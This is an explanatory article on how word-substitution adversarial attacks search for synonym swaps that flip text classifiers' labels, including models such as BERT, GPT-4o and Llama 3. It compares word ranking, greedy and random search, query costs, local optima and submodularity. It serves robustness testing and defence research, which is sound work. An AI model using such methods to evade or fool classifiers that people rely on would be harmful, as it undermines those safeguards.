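# Random and deterministic search in adversarial text attacks, and the problem of local optima

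## What a word-substitution attack searches for

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms to make a text classifier give the wrong answer. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial text and the classifier the victim model. An attacker who cannot look inside the model has to find the right replacements by trial, so much of the research concerns how to search: which word to change next, and whether to undo a change that turned out badly. Many attacks make these decisions by fixed rules. A line of papers since 2023 argues that fixed rules leave a search stuck at mediocre texts and that some randomness lets it move on to better ones.

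*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example from film reviewing. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 percent confidence. An attack then replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the same classifier labelled the phrase negative with a confidence that rounds to 100 percent. The second label is an error because the opinion has not changed. The classifier would also label "Terrible performance by the actor" negative, but that label would be correct.

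Researchers make adversarial texts to test how robust a classifier is and to train better ones. Morris and colleagues trained a small neural network on film-review sentences. It classified 77.3 percent of its test sentences correctly, but only 2.2 percent after a widely used attack called TextFooler altered them. Training on TextFooler's adversarial texts raised accuracy under attack to 29.6 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences to 61.9 percent.

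The quality of the search matters because a failed attack proves little. The classifier may be robust, or a better search may have broken it. Certification avoids this ambiguity. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to prove that the label stays the same for every text that synonym replacement can produce from a given input. A search can only show that the label can change, by finding one text that changes it.

### The four parts of an attack

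Morris and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of a goal, a way of generating changes, a set of constraints and a search method. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still uses this scheme to describe attacks that edit words or characters.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. With only two labels, the two goals are the same.

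A word-substitution attack draws its changes from a list of substitutes for each word. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual sources of these substitutes, and each has a flaw. Looking a word up in a thesaurus such as WordNet does not show which sense the text uses. Word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, place words from similar contexts close together, so "fast" can be a neighbour of "slow". Many attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to push such pairs apart. A language model can propose words that fit the sentence, but they may still change its meaning.

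Constraints exclude unsuitable texts. Typical constraints require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, prevent words such as "the" from being replaced, or set a minimum similarity in meaning between the original and new texts. The substitutes and constraints together define the search space, the set of all texts that the attack may produce from one input. The search method determines which of those texts the attack tries.

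The search space can greatly change an attack's success rate even when the search method stays the same. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the same search against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews in three search spaces. It succeeded on 39.5 percent of inputs with substitutes from word embeddings, 63.2 percent with WordNet and 93.2 percent with HowNet, a database that groups words by units of meaning, though the constraints also differed somewhat. Search methods should therefore be compared in the same search space. Yoo and colleagues point to a 2019 paper that declared a random sampling method superior to an earlier genetic algorithm, but had dropped the constraints on meaning under which the genetic algorithm worked.

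### How many texts there are

Suppose a text has W words and each word has T substitutes. Every word then offers T + 1 options, since it can also stay as it is, and the choices multiply. Leaving out the unchanged original, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*. In "I love this movie", the word "love" can become "like" or "favor", and "movie" can become "film" or "picture". The other two words have no substitutes. That gives 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 altered texts.

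A review of 20 words with five substitutes each has 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 quadrillion, altered versions. Trying them all at a thousand texts a second would take about 116,000 years. Constraints rule out many of these texts, but not nearly enough to make exhaustive search practical.

Most of the 3.7 quadrillion combinations are of no interest because they change most of the words. Only 100 change exactly one word, 4,750 change two and 142,500 change three. An attacker who hopes to change only one or two words has far fewer combinations to search, though still many by the standards of real attacks. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed between 50 and 150 trials per text on a set of film reviews that average 20 words. With five substitutes per word, 150 trials would cover every one-word change and about one percent of the two-word changes. For their longest reviews, which average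 215 words, they allowed at most 1,000 trials, too few to cover even the 1,075 one-word changes.

Liu and colleagues show that choosing the best combination belongs to a class of problems that is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Every practical attack is therefore a heuristic that searches a tiny part of the space and may miss a text that would have worked.

### The score and the attacker's feedback

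To choose between texts that do not yet change the label, a search needs a number to raise. Yoo and colleagues use the standard one for untargeted attacks:

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where x′ is the altered text, y is the true label and F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim model assigns to that label. "Perfect performance by the actor" has a score of about 0.01, and the version with "Spotless" a score close to 1. With two labels, the answer flips when the score passes 0.5. With K labels it cannot flip below 0.5 and must have flipped above 1 − 1/K, which is 0.75 for a classifier that sorts news into four topics. In between, it depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong labels.

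Each text the attacker submits to the victim model counts as one query. In a soft-label attack, the model returns its probabilities, so a single query shows whether a change made a wrong label more likely, even if the predicted label stayed the same. In a hard-label attack, the model returns only its predicted label. Guo and colleagues consider hard-label attacks more practical because most commercial services do not provide confidence scores.

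Many hard-label attacks, which have access only to the model's predicted label, begin with a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then look for one that is closer to the original and still gets the wrong label. Guo and colleagues define their problem as maximising the quality of the text, meaning its similarity to the original and its fluency, subject to a wrong label and a limit on queries. A hard-label search that gets stuck has already fooled the model but has stopped getting closer to the original, whereas a stuck soft-label search has stopped raising the probability of a wrong label.

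### What researchers measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a text that changes the label. Some papers, such as the defence benchmark *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), also report accuracy under attack. If the attack skips texts that the victim model already misclassifies, accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate. TextFooler's reduction of accuracy from 77.3 to 2.2 percent thus corresponds to a success rate of about 97 percent.

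Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the average number of queries it makes. Queries can cost money, and sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. A word-ranking search orders the words by importance before it changes any, and the ordering alone typically takes one query per word. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to reduce this number, which is high for long texts.

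The average is less straightforward than it looks. Yoo and colleagues average over successful attacks only, which leaves out whatever a search spent on the inputs where it failed, and so flatters a search that succeeds only on easy inputs. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) counts the queries made during the attack but not those made while training the attacker, on the ground that the training uses cheap models offline. The success rate within a fixed budget is a fairer basis for comparison. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, give such figures for a hard-label attack with 100 queries per text:

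| Victim model | Success on short film reviews | Success on longer Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| Gemma 3, without task-specific training | 62.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 32.1% | 3.9% |

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are openly available language models from Google and Alibaba, much newer than BERT though no longer new. Newer models are evidently still vulnerable, but success rates depend so much on the length of the text and how the model was trained that a rate reported without these details means little.

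The remaining metrics measure how much the attack damaged the text. The modification rate is the share of words changed, which is one in five for the "Spotless" example. Semantic similarity is usually the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the original and altered texts, often produced by the Universal Sentence Encoder. To measure fluency, researchers count new grammatical errors or compute perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

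These measures can reveal differences between attacks with the same success rate. Guo and colleagues ran four hard-label attacks, one of them new, against a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 50 queries per short film review. All four succeeded 71.7 percent of the time because they used the same procedure to find the first adversarial text. But the new attack changed 19.8 percent of the words, while the other three changed between 31.8 and 33.2 percent.

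None of the automatic measures can establish whether an altered text kept its meaning. Roth and colleagues judged in 2021 that automatic similarity was not yet close to human judgement, and a small human test by Guo and colleagues suggests that the problem remains. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered texts per attack. For the new attack, which did best, their labels matched the original ones on 90.6 percent of long reviews but only 70.4 percent of short ones. Some short reviews may have been unclear before they were altered, but GPT-4o, used as a second judge, labelled 91.5 percent of the original short reviews correctly and only 66.2 percent of a comparable set of altered ones. A fair number of the attacks counted as successes on short texts therefore probably changed the opinion expressed, so the victim model was right to change its answer.

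### The case for random search

A deterministic search makes the same changes every time it runs on the same text and victim model. A stochastic search makes some choices at random, so two runs can produce different texts.

A random search can still use the model's output to decide which words to favour. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) measures how far the model's support for the true label drops when each word is deleted, then uses the softmax function to turn these drops into probabilities, so words with larger drops are more likely to be picked. In a three-word text with drops of 2, 1 and 0, the search would pick the words with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most important word is usually picked early, but the least important one always has some chance of being picked.

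The same paper makes the argument for random search in its plainest form. Existing attacks follow deterministic rules, it says, and such rules fail to produce the best adversarial texts, whereas a random rule for accepting changes can keep the search from getting stuck in local optima. A local optimum is a text that no single permitted change improves, although a better text exists further away. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, repeat the reasoning when they explain that their attack picks words at random to avoid local optima. The argument needs four premises:

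1. Local optima exist in this problem.
2. Word-ranking searches end in them.
3. Determinism is the reason, as opposed to some other feature of these searches.
4. Escaping is worth the extra queries.

An attack can find only the substitutes that are on its list. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) illustrates the failure of ranking words by importance with the review "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". A word-ranking attack called PWWS replaced the three highest-ranked words, "movie", "not" and "hate", and the classifier still classified the review as negative. The paper's random search changed only "because" to "as", which flipped the classification. "Because" had an importance just below zero, so the ranking did point to the wrong words. But a greedy search, which is also deterministic, tries every one-word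 change at its first step and would have found "as" immediately if the word was on its list. "As" may not have been on PWWS's list, because PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, while the random search took its own from a language model and HowNet.

Other critics object to word-ranking searches for reasons other than determinism. Guo and colleagues object that such a search never revisits a change once it has made it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) argues that replacing words in order of importance leads to unnecessary changes. It proposes beam search instead, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and can be deterministic.

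Researchers disagreed about the fourth premise before *Fraud's Bargain Attack* appeared. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) states in its subtitle that simple heuristics suffice for attacks on text. That same year, Liu and colleagues found that simple heuristics had unsatisfactory success rates, but that searches which maintain a population of texts needed too many queries.

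## How ranking and greedy searches choose their changes

Word ranking is the most common method in word-substitution attacks. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their toolkit, eight rank the words first. Newer work also ranks words. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla-language models, names TextFooler as a standard baseline and includes its own attack that ranks words and then substitutes them. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also works through the words in a set order, starting with those that most raise the probability of a particular wrong label.

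### Word ranking step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which runs as follows:

1. Query the unchanged text to get the probability of its true label.
2. Delete each word in turn and query the shortened text. The more the probability falls, the more important the word.
3. Sort the words by importance and remove stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list.
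4. For the first word on the list, collect up to 50 synonyms, discard those with the wrong part of speech or too large an effect on the sentence's meaning, and query the text with each of the others in place.
5. If any synonym flips the label, keep the one that stays closest to the original meaning and stop.
6. If none does, keep the synonym that lowers the true label's probability most, or the old word if no synonym lowers it. Then go to the next word on the list.

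The attack fails if the list runs out before the label flips. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a negative film review described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which flipped the classifier's label.

Because TextFooler never revisits a change, a first replacement that the third makes unnecessary stays in the text anyway.

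### Measures of importance

Attacks differ mainly in how they order the words. The simplest measure replaces word i with a marker for an unknown word and takes the fall in the true label's probability:

importance(i) = F_y(x) − F_y(x with word i unknown).

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack built around a second copy of BERT. The attack replaces each word in turn with [MASK], BERT's marker for a hidden word, and ranks the words by how much this lowers the target model's raw output, rather than its probability, for the correct label.

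TextFooler deletes the word instead. If the deletion leaves the label as it was, importance is the same subtraction as before. If the deletion flips the label to some other label z, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of z:

importance(i) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x without i)] + [F_z(x without i) − F_z(x)].

With two labels, the second bracket always equals the first, so the extra term doubles the importance of any word whose deletion flips the label. Those words already had the largest falls, so doubling their importance doesn't change the ranking. The term can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels.

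Deletion and the unknown-word marker both show what happens when a word disappears, but an attack has to put another word in its place. A word may matter a great deal to the classifier and have no useful substitute. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, tried to deal with this in PWWS, which takes its name from the paper's title. It computes

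H(i) = softmax(S)_i × ΔP(i),

where S holds the unknown-word importance of every word and ΔP(i) is the fall in probability that the word's best substitute achieves by itself. PWWS sorts the words by H.

In practice, PWWS orders words mostly by how much their best substitutes lower the probability of the correct class. The softmax over word importance has less influence than the method's name suggests, because importance is a difference between two probabilities and rarely gets far from zero. A word with an importance of 0.4 receives only e^0.4, or about 1.5, times the weight of a word with an importance of zero. If the best substitute for the first word lowers the probability by 0.10 and the best substitute for the second lowers it by 0.16, the weighted values are in the ratio 0.15 to 0.16, and PWWS replaces the second word first.

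Ren and colleagues' own comparison suggests that this is what helps. They attacked a convolutional network, a type of classifier that was common before BERT, on long film reviews. Replacing words in reading order cut its accuracy to 10.0 percent, and ordering them by unknown-word importance cut it only slightly further, to 9.6 percent. PWWS cut it to 5.5 percent and changed 3.8 percent of the words, while the other two methods each changed about 15 percent. However, PWWS has to try every substitute for every word before it makes its first change.

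Yoo and colleagues use a fourth measure of a word's importance, the length of the gradient of the model's error with respect to the word's embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the embedding changes. One forward and one backward pass through the model cover all the words, whereas deletion needs a query for each. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, multiplied the gradient by the word's embedding and found that this picked the same words for removal as deleting them one at a time. But computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker can't use this measure directly against a commercial service.

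The ranking clearly carries information, since attacks work less well without it. Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words while changing the same share of the text. A BERT classifier of short film reviews kept 68.3 percent accuracy with the random choice, against 11.5 percent with the ranking. Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attack reduced accuracy to 7.9 percent when it started with the most important words, 20.2 percent with a random order and 27.2 percent when it started with the least important. Part of the gap in the TextFooler test comes from the fixed share of changed words, though, since Yoo and colleagues usually found a much smaller gap when a random order could continue through the whole text.

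### Greedy search and what it costs

Greedy search does not rank words. It tries every one-word change, keeps the best text, and then tries every position again. Papers use "greedy" loosely. Morris and colleagues label word ranking "Greedy-WIR", and other papers simply call it greedy search, although it tries substitutes at only one position at a time.

The costs follow from the two procedures. Take a text of W words with T substitutes each, and leave out the one query for the original text. A word-ranking search that measures importance by deletion spends W queries on the ranking and T on each word it then tries to replace. If it gets through the whole list, the total is

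W + WT = W(T + 1),

which is of order WT. Greedy search spends WT queries on its first change. If it may change each word only once, as in Yoo and colleagues' version, its second change costs (W − 1)T, its third (W − 2)T, and so on down to T. The total is

T × W(W + 1)/2,

which is of order W²T. Most successful attacks stop long before that. After k changes, the ranking search has used W + kT queries if every word it tried led to a change, and greedy search has used T[kW − k(k − 1)/2].

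With five substitutes per word, the figures are:

| Search | 20-word text | 150-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Word ranking, one word in ten changed | 30 | 225 |
| Greedy, one word in ten changed | 195 | 10,725 |
| Word ranking, every word changed | 120 | 900 |
| Greedy, every word changed | 1,050 | 56,625 |

The longer text has 7.5 times as many words. Word ranking needs 7.5 times as many queries for it, but greedy search needs about 54 times as many.

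Measured query counts grow similarly. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words and 827 for reviews of about 152 words, a fivefold increase. Both figures are higher than the table implies because TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word instead of five. They are still well below the maximum because TextFooler's filters remove many synonyms and most attacks end early.

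Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of changes somewhat overstates the computation greedy search needs, because it tends to need fewer changes. On Yelp reviews that every search method attacked successfully, Yoo and colleagues' greedy search changed 3.4 percent of the words and ranking by deletion changed 6.9 percent. Halving the number of changes roughly halves the computation for greedy search, but it still needs far more than ranking does on a long review.

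PWWS falls between the two. It uses W queries to measure each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown token, and WT queries to find the best substitute for each word. After that, it needs only one query per change. For a 20-word text with five substitutes per word, this takes 120 queries before the first change. In its simplest form, PWWS then tries at most 20 texts, each with one more replacement than the last. It doesn't try any other combinations of the substitutes it scored.

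### What a ranking search fixes early

TextFooler measures importance once, on the unchanged text, so the order of the words stays the same throughout the attack.

A ranking search also fixes its substitutes, at a point that varies between attacks. PWWS chooses all of them using the original text. TextFooler chooses each substitute when it reaches the word, testing synonyms in the current text, so its choice accounts for earlier changes but not later ones. BERT-Attack runs its language model once, on the original text, to list candidates for every position, then picks from each list by querying the current text.

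Some attacks also limit in advance how many words they may change. BERT-Attack considers only a set percentage of the most important words. This helps preserve the meaning, but it can make more attacks fail. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* tests a word-ranking attack on film reviews that average 215 words. The attack succeeded on 18 percent of them with at most three changes, 27 percent with five, 56 percent with 15 and 99 percent with no limit. Most of the failures under the limit therefore occurred because the attack ran out of changes while the score could still rise, not because it was stuck at a local optimum.

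Fixing the order of words or their substitutes in advance is separate from being deterministic. Greedy search is deterministic but fixes neither in advance. A search that went through the words once in random order would be stochastic, but it would still be unable to revise an earlier choice. A ranking search can, however, undo some of its changes afterwards. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces words in a set order until the text has moved far enough from the original, then restores the original words where the replacements mattered least. When a word-ranking search does badly, its early commitments are therefore at least as plausible a cause as its lack of randomness.

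### Why importance changes during the attack

Modern classifiers interpret words in combination, so a ranking made on the unchanged text can become wrong as the text is changed. It would stay correct if each word contributed a fixed amount to the classifier's decision, whatever the other words were.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.80 of being positive. Replacing "funny" would lower that by 0.20, replacing "hilarious" by 0.19 and replacing "charming" by 0.15. "Funny" and "hilarious" provide much the same evidence, so after "funny" is replaced, replacing "hilarious" lowers the probability by only 0.02 more. A ranking search replaces the three words in their original order, and the probability falls to 0.60, 0.58 and then 0.43. Greedy search measures the effect of each replacement again after the first change, finds that "charming" is now the better choice, and reaches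 0.45 in two changes. Both attacks succeed by bringing the probability below 0.50, but the ranking search needs three replacements and greedy search needs two.

Ranking can also underrate words. If either of two words is enough to keep the label positive, deleting just one changes little, so both rank near the bottom of the list. Once one is gone, the label depends on the other. Rescoring would reveal this, but only after something had led the search to change the first word.

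Feng and colleagues found large shifts of this kind in real models. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question and measured the importance of all the remaining words again. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement because of a contest, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. They tested question-answering software from before BERT and deleted words until the questions made no sense. Replacing a word with a synonym disturbs a text much less, so the shifts in an ordinary attack are probably smaller. I still expect the ranking to get less reliable with each change, and so to be a bigger problem for long texts that need many changes than for short ones that need one or two.

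### Cheaper ways to find the important words

An attacker could measure importance again after every change, but that would take about W more queries each time. Most research has instead tried to make the first ranking with fewer queries. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) combined attention scores, which estimate how much weight a model puts on each word, with a hashing method that reduces the number of synonyms to test. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) used the record of earlier queries to estimate which words tend to lead to a successful attack.

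*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) adapts binary search. The method removes each half of the text in turn and continues with the half whose removal lowered the probability more. It repeats this until one word is left. Each split takes two queries, so finding the first word takes about 2 log₂ W, or eight for a 16-word text. The method stores the probabilities from each split, so the next words take fewer queries to find. On long film reviews, it found the first word in 17 queries and the first ten in 57, while scoring every word took about 231.

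However, BinarySelect often finds different words than a ranking by deletion does. In 583 of 1,000 film reviews, the word that ranked first by deletion was not among the first ten that BinarySelect found. Ten words picked at random missed it in 921 reviews. The half of a review whose removal has the larger combined effect may not contain the most important single word. On Yelp reviews, BinarySelect reduced the number of queries by 32 percent and the success rate by five percentage points.

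*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, the 2025 follow-up, presents methods meant to keep the reduction in queries without making the attack less effective. Its general method splits the text into N parts instead of two. When N equals the number of words, this is the same as scoring every word. Hybrid Select splits the text until a part contains no more than about 10 percent of the words, then scores the words in that part one by one. A sentence-level version makes its first split at sentence boundaries to avoid cutting phrases in half. Dynamic Select chooses N according to the length of the text, using the value that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of examples.

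The researchers tested these methods on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news items, with 1,000 texts from each dataset and substitutes from WordNet. Their six victim models were DistilBERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3, the newest of which dates from 2024. On the long film reviews, the sentence-level version with N = 3 compared with scoring every word as follows:

| Victim model | Every word: success | Every word: queries | Sentence-level hybrid: success | Sentence-level hybrid: queries |
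|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 425 | 98% | 362 |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 303 | 71% | 302 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 593 | 98% | 443 |
| GPT-Neo | 98% | 462 | 98% | 445 |
| T5 | 99% | 412 | 98% | 368 |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 430 | 97% | 454 |

The study's headline saving of about 26 percent compares 362 queries against DistilBERT with BinarySelect's 484. The saving is 15 percent when compared with scoring every word. It almost disappears for DeBERTa, and attacks on Llama 3 take slightly more queries, though another variant reduced the number for Llama 3 from 430 to 415. Against GPT-2 on Yelp reviews, no variant used fewer than the 355 queries that scoring every word required. Hybrid Select did better on film reviews of about 20 words, where it reduced the queries against DistilBERT from 50 to 38 with no loss of success.

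Such methods can save only a limited number of queries. Scoring every word of a 215-word review takes about 215 queries, roughly half of the 425 that the whole attack on DistilBERT used. The attack uses the other half to try substitutes, and it needs more queries for this when it chooses worse words to replace. The sentence-level attack on DistilBERT changed 9 percent of the words, compared with 7 percent when the attack scored every word. PWWS changed only 5 percent and succeeded on every review, but needed 1,498 queries on average.

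The GPT-2 result is unusual because a less exact ranking that takes less computation raised the success rate from 90 to 98 percent. Neither attack had a limit on how many words it could change, so such a limit can't explain the difference. Changing the words in a different order must have led the attacks to different texts, and on some reviews the order by measured importance led to a worse one.

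## What a local optimum is, and when a search stops at one

A ranking search can end at a weak adversarial text without being stuck at a local optimum. It may have ruled out the change it needed, run out of queries, or already found the best text available. Telling these cases apart requires a precise definition of a local optimum.

### The definition

Liu and colleagues describe an altered text by the set S of substitutions that the attack has made, and write f(S) for its score. The text is a local optimum if no change of these three kinds raises the score:

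- an insertion, which replaces a word that is still in its original form: f(S) ≥ f(S ∪ {e});
- a deletion, which puts an original word back: f(S) ≥ f(S \ {e});
- an exchange, which drops one substitution and makes another: f(S) ≥ f((S \ {e}) ∪ {v}).

Suppose an attack on "I love this movie" has reached "I like this movie". An insertion can change "movie" to "film" or "picture", a deletion can restore "love", and an exchange can change "like" to "favor". If none of these four texts scores higher than the current one, the attack has reached a local optimum. This holds even if one of them has the same score, because the conditions use ≥.

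As written, the exchange condition also covers changes to two different words, such as from "I like this movie" to "I love this film". Liu and colleagues' example includes only exchanges at the same word, and their limit on queries per step fits that narrower reading. Under that reading, every text has exactly WT neighbours, since each of the W words can take T other forms. A 20-word text with five substitutes per word has 100 neighbours. Under the broader reading, the same text has 280 neighbours once two of its words have changed.

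Whether a text is a local optimum therefore depends on the neighbourhood, the set of texts the search can reach in one move. A larger neighbourhood leaves fewer local optima but takes more queries to check. If one move could change up to two words, the 20-word text would have 4,850 neighbours instead of 100. If one move could reach any text, only the best text would be a local optimum, and checking its neighbours would mean trying the whole search space. Greedy search has a smaller neighbourhood than the one in the definition, because it only makes insertions.

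### A constructed example

Take an invented text in which three words, A, B and C, have one substitute each. The label flips when the score passes 0.50.

| Words changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.28 |
| A and C | 0.29 |
| B and C | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.40 |

The only way to flip the label is to change both B and C. Changing only one of them does little, as happens when either of two words is enough to keep the classifier's label.

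Greedy search tries the three one-word changes and keeps A, which scores 0.30. Adding B would lower the score to 0.28 and adding C would lower it to 0.29, so the search stops. The text with only A changed meets the full definition of a local optimum because undoing A or replacing it also lowers the score. Undoing A returns the score to 0.10, replacing A with B gives 0.20, and replacing A with C gives 0.15.

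A word-ranking search that uses the one-word scores tries the words in the order A, B, C. If it keeps only changes that raise the score, it also ends at 0.30. If it must change every word, the score is 0.30 after the first change, 0.28 after the second and 0.40 after the third. The final text is not a local optimum, because restoring A's original word would raise the score to 0.60 and flip the label.

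The order matters more here than whether the search is deterministic. A search that keeps only improvements succeeds with two of the six possible orders, B-C-A and C-B-A. If it picked its order at random, it would succeed one time in three, while a deterministic search that started with B and C would succeed every time.

Whether a text is a local optimum also depends on the neighbourhood. A search that could insert two substitutions at once could go from the text with only A changed to the text with all three words changed, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.40, and then restore A. The text with only A changed is therefore not a local optimum for that search. For a search that can only insert substitutions, the text with all three words changed counts as a local optimum because no word is left to change.

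### Four ways to fail

The example shows two kinds of failure that look the same in a success rate. Greedy search stops at a local optimum. The ranking search that must change every word stops at a text that has a better neighbour, but it cannot reach that neighbour because it cannot undo its first change.

A third reason a search can fail is that no text in the search space flips the label. In the example, this would happen if changing B and C scored only 0.45, and even an exhaustive search would then fail. Finally, a search can run out of queries. With a budget of four, it could test the original and the three one-word changes but no combination of them.

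Each failure needs a different remedy. A search that cannot undo its changes needs a deletion or exchange move, and either can be deterministic, as the restoring step of *SEP-Attack* is. If the search space holds no successful text, only more substitutes or looser constraints can help. PWWS's failure on the review about thrillers may have been of this kind. A search that has run out of budget needs more queries or more permitted changes. Only a search at a local optimum needs something that a better one-step move cannot provide, such as a larger neighbourhood, a different starting point or a rule that temporarily accepts lower scores.

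A researcher can check whether a failed attack ended at a local optimum by testing every neighbour of its final text. This takes up to WT queries, which is practical only for short texts. If a neighbour scores higher, the search either could not make that change or ran out of budget. If none does, the text is a local optimum, but it may also be the best text there is, which the researcher can rule out only by finding a better one.

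### Why finding the best text is hard

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best text is NP-hard by encoding a known hard problem, subset sum, in a classifier. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. In the encoding, each word of a text carries one of the numbers, its substitute carries zero, and the score rises as the text's total gets closer to the target. A method that always found the best text quickly would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and nobody knows of a method that does.

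This construction can also produce local optima. For example, if the numbers are 5, 6 and 10 and the target is 10, the unchanged text has a total of 21. Greedy search replaces the word that carries 10, which brings the total to 11, and no single insertion, deletion or exchange then brings it closer to the target. Replacing the words that carry 5 and 6 instead would give the best text, with a total of exactly 10.

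So local optima can exist in this problem. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible classifiers, and searching may be much easier against a classifier trained on film reviews than against one built to encode arithmetic.

### Diminishing returns

One property that would make the search easier is submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. A score f is submodular if, for any set of changes X contained in a larger set Y, and any change e outside Y,

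f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

In other words, a change adds no more to a text that already has many changes than to one that has only some of those changes. Replacing "hilarious" had diminishing returns in the earlier example because it achieved much less once "funny" was gone.

The A-B-C example violates the condition. Changing C adds 0.05 to the score of the original text but 0.40 once B has changed. Under submodularity, B and C together could add at most 0.15, the sum of what each adds alone, but they add 0.50. When a score is submodular, two weak changes cannot combine into a strong pair like this, so testing one change at a time is a much better guide.

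Many results also require the score to be monotone, meaning an extra change never lowers it. The example violates this as well, since changing both A and B scores less than changing A alone.

Lei and colleagues avoid the second problem by how they define the score. Their search chooses a set of up to m word positions, and the set's score is the highest output for the target label that any combination of substitutes at those positions can produce. Any position in the set may keep its original word, so adding a position never lowers the score. In the A-B-C example, the set of A and B would score 0.30 instead of 0.28. The score would still not be submodular, because C would add 0.05 alone and 0.40 after B.

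Lei and colleagues then proved that the score is submodular for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network, which passes a set of filters over short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. Suppose a filter's strongest response is 0.4 and a change would produce a response of 0.7, adding 0.3. If earlier changes have already raised the strongest response to 0.6, the same change adds only 0.1. Adding up such filters preserves the diminishing returns, provided that:

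- the windows do not overlap;
- the weights that combine the filters are not negative;
- no permitted substitute lowers any filter's response;
- the network has no softmax layer and no dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network.

The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The summary has to be a single number, and the weights on it have to be positive. The network's activation function, which transforms the summary at each step, has to be non-decreasing and concave, so that each further increase in its input has less effect. The usual choices do not fully meet the concavity condition, since sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs and ReLU is convex.

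For networks that meet these conditions, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best score possible with m positions. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units instead of one, so their theorem does not cover it. Neither theorem covers BERT or the language models that followed it.

### What real classifiers do

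Liu and colleagues found a violation in a BERT classifier of film reviews. They measured the probability of the label "negative", the label their attack was aiming for, on four versions of one text:

| Substitutes in the text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00002432 |
| "get" | 0.00002724 |
| "cinema" | 0.00002664 |
| "cinema" and "get" | 0.00003141 |

Adding "get" raises the probability by 0.00000292 in the original text and by 0.00000477 once the text contains "cinema". Submodularity would require the second gain to be no larger than the first.

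They also tested 100 inputs from each of three datasets: news items with a convolutional network, short film reviews with a recurrent network, and long film reviews with BERT. The score was submodular for one of the 300 inputs, a short review. It was not submodular for any of the news items, although a convolutional network is the type of model closest to the one in Lei and colleagues' first theorem.

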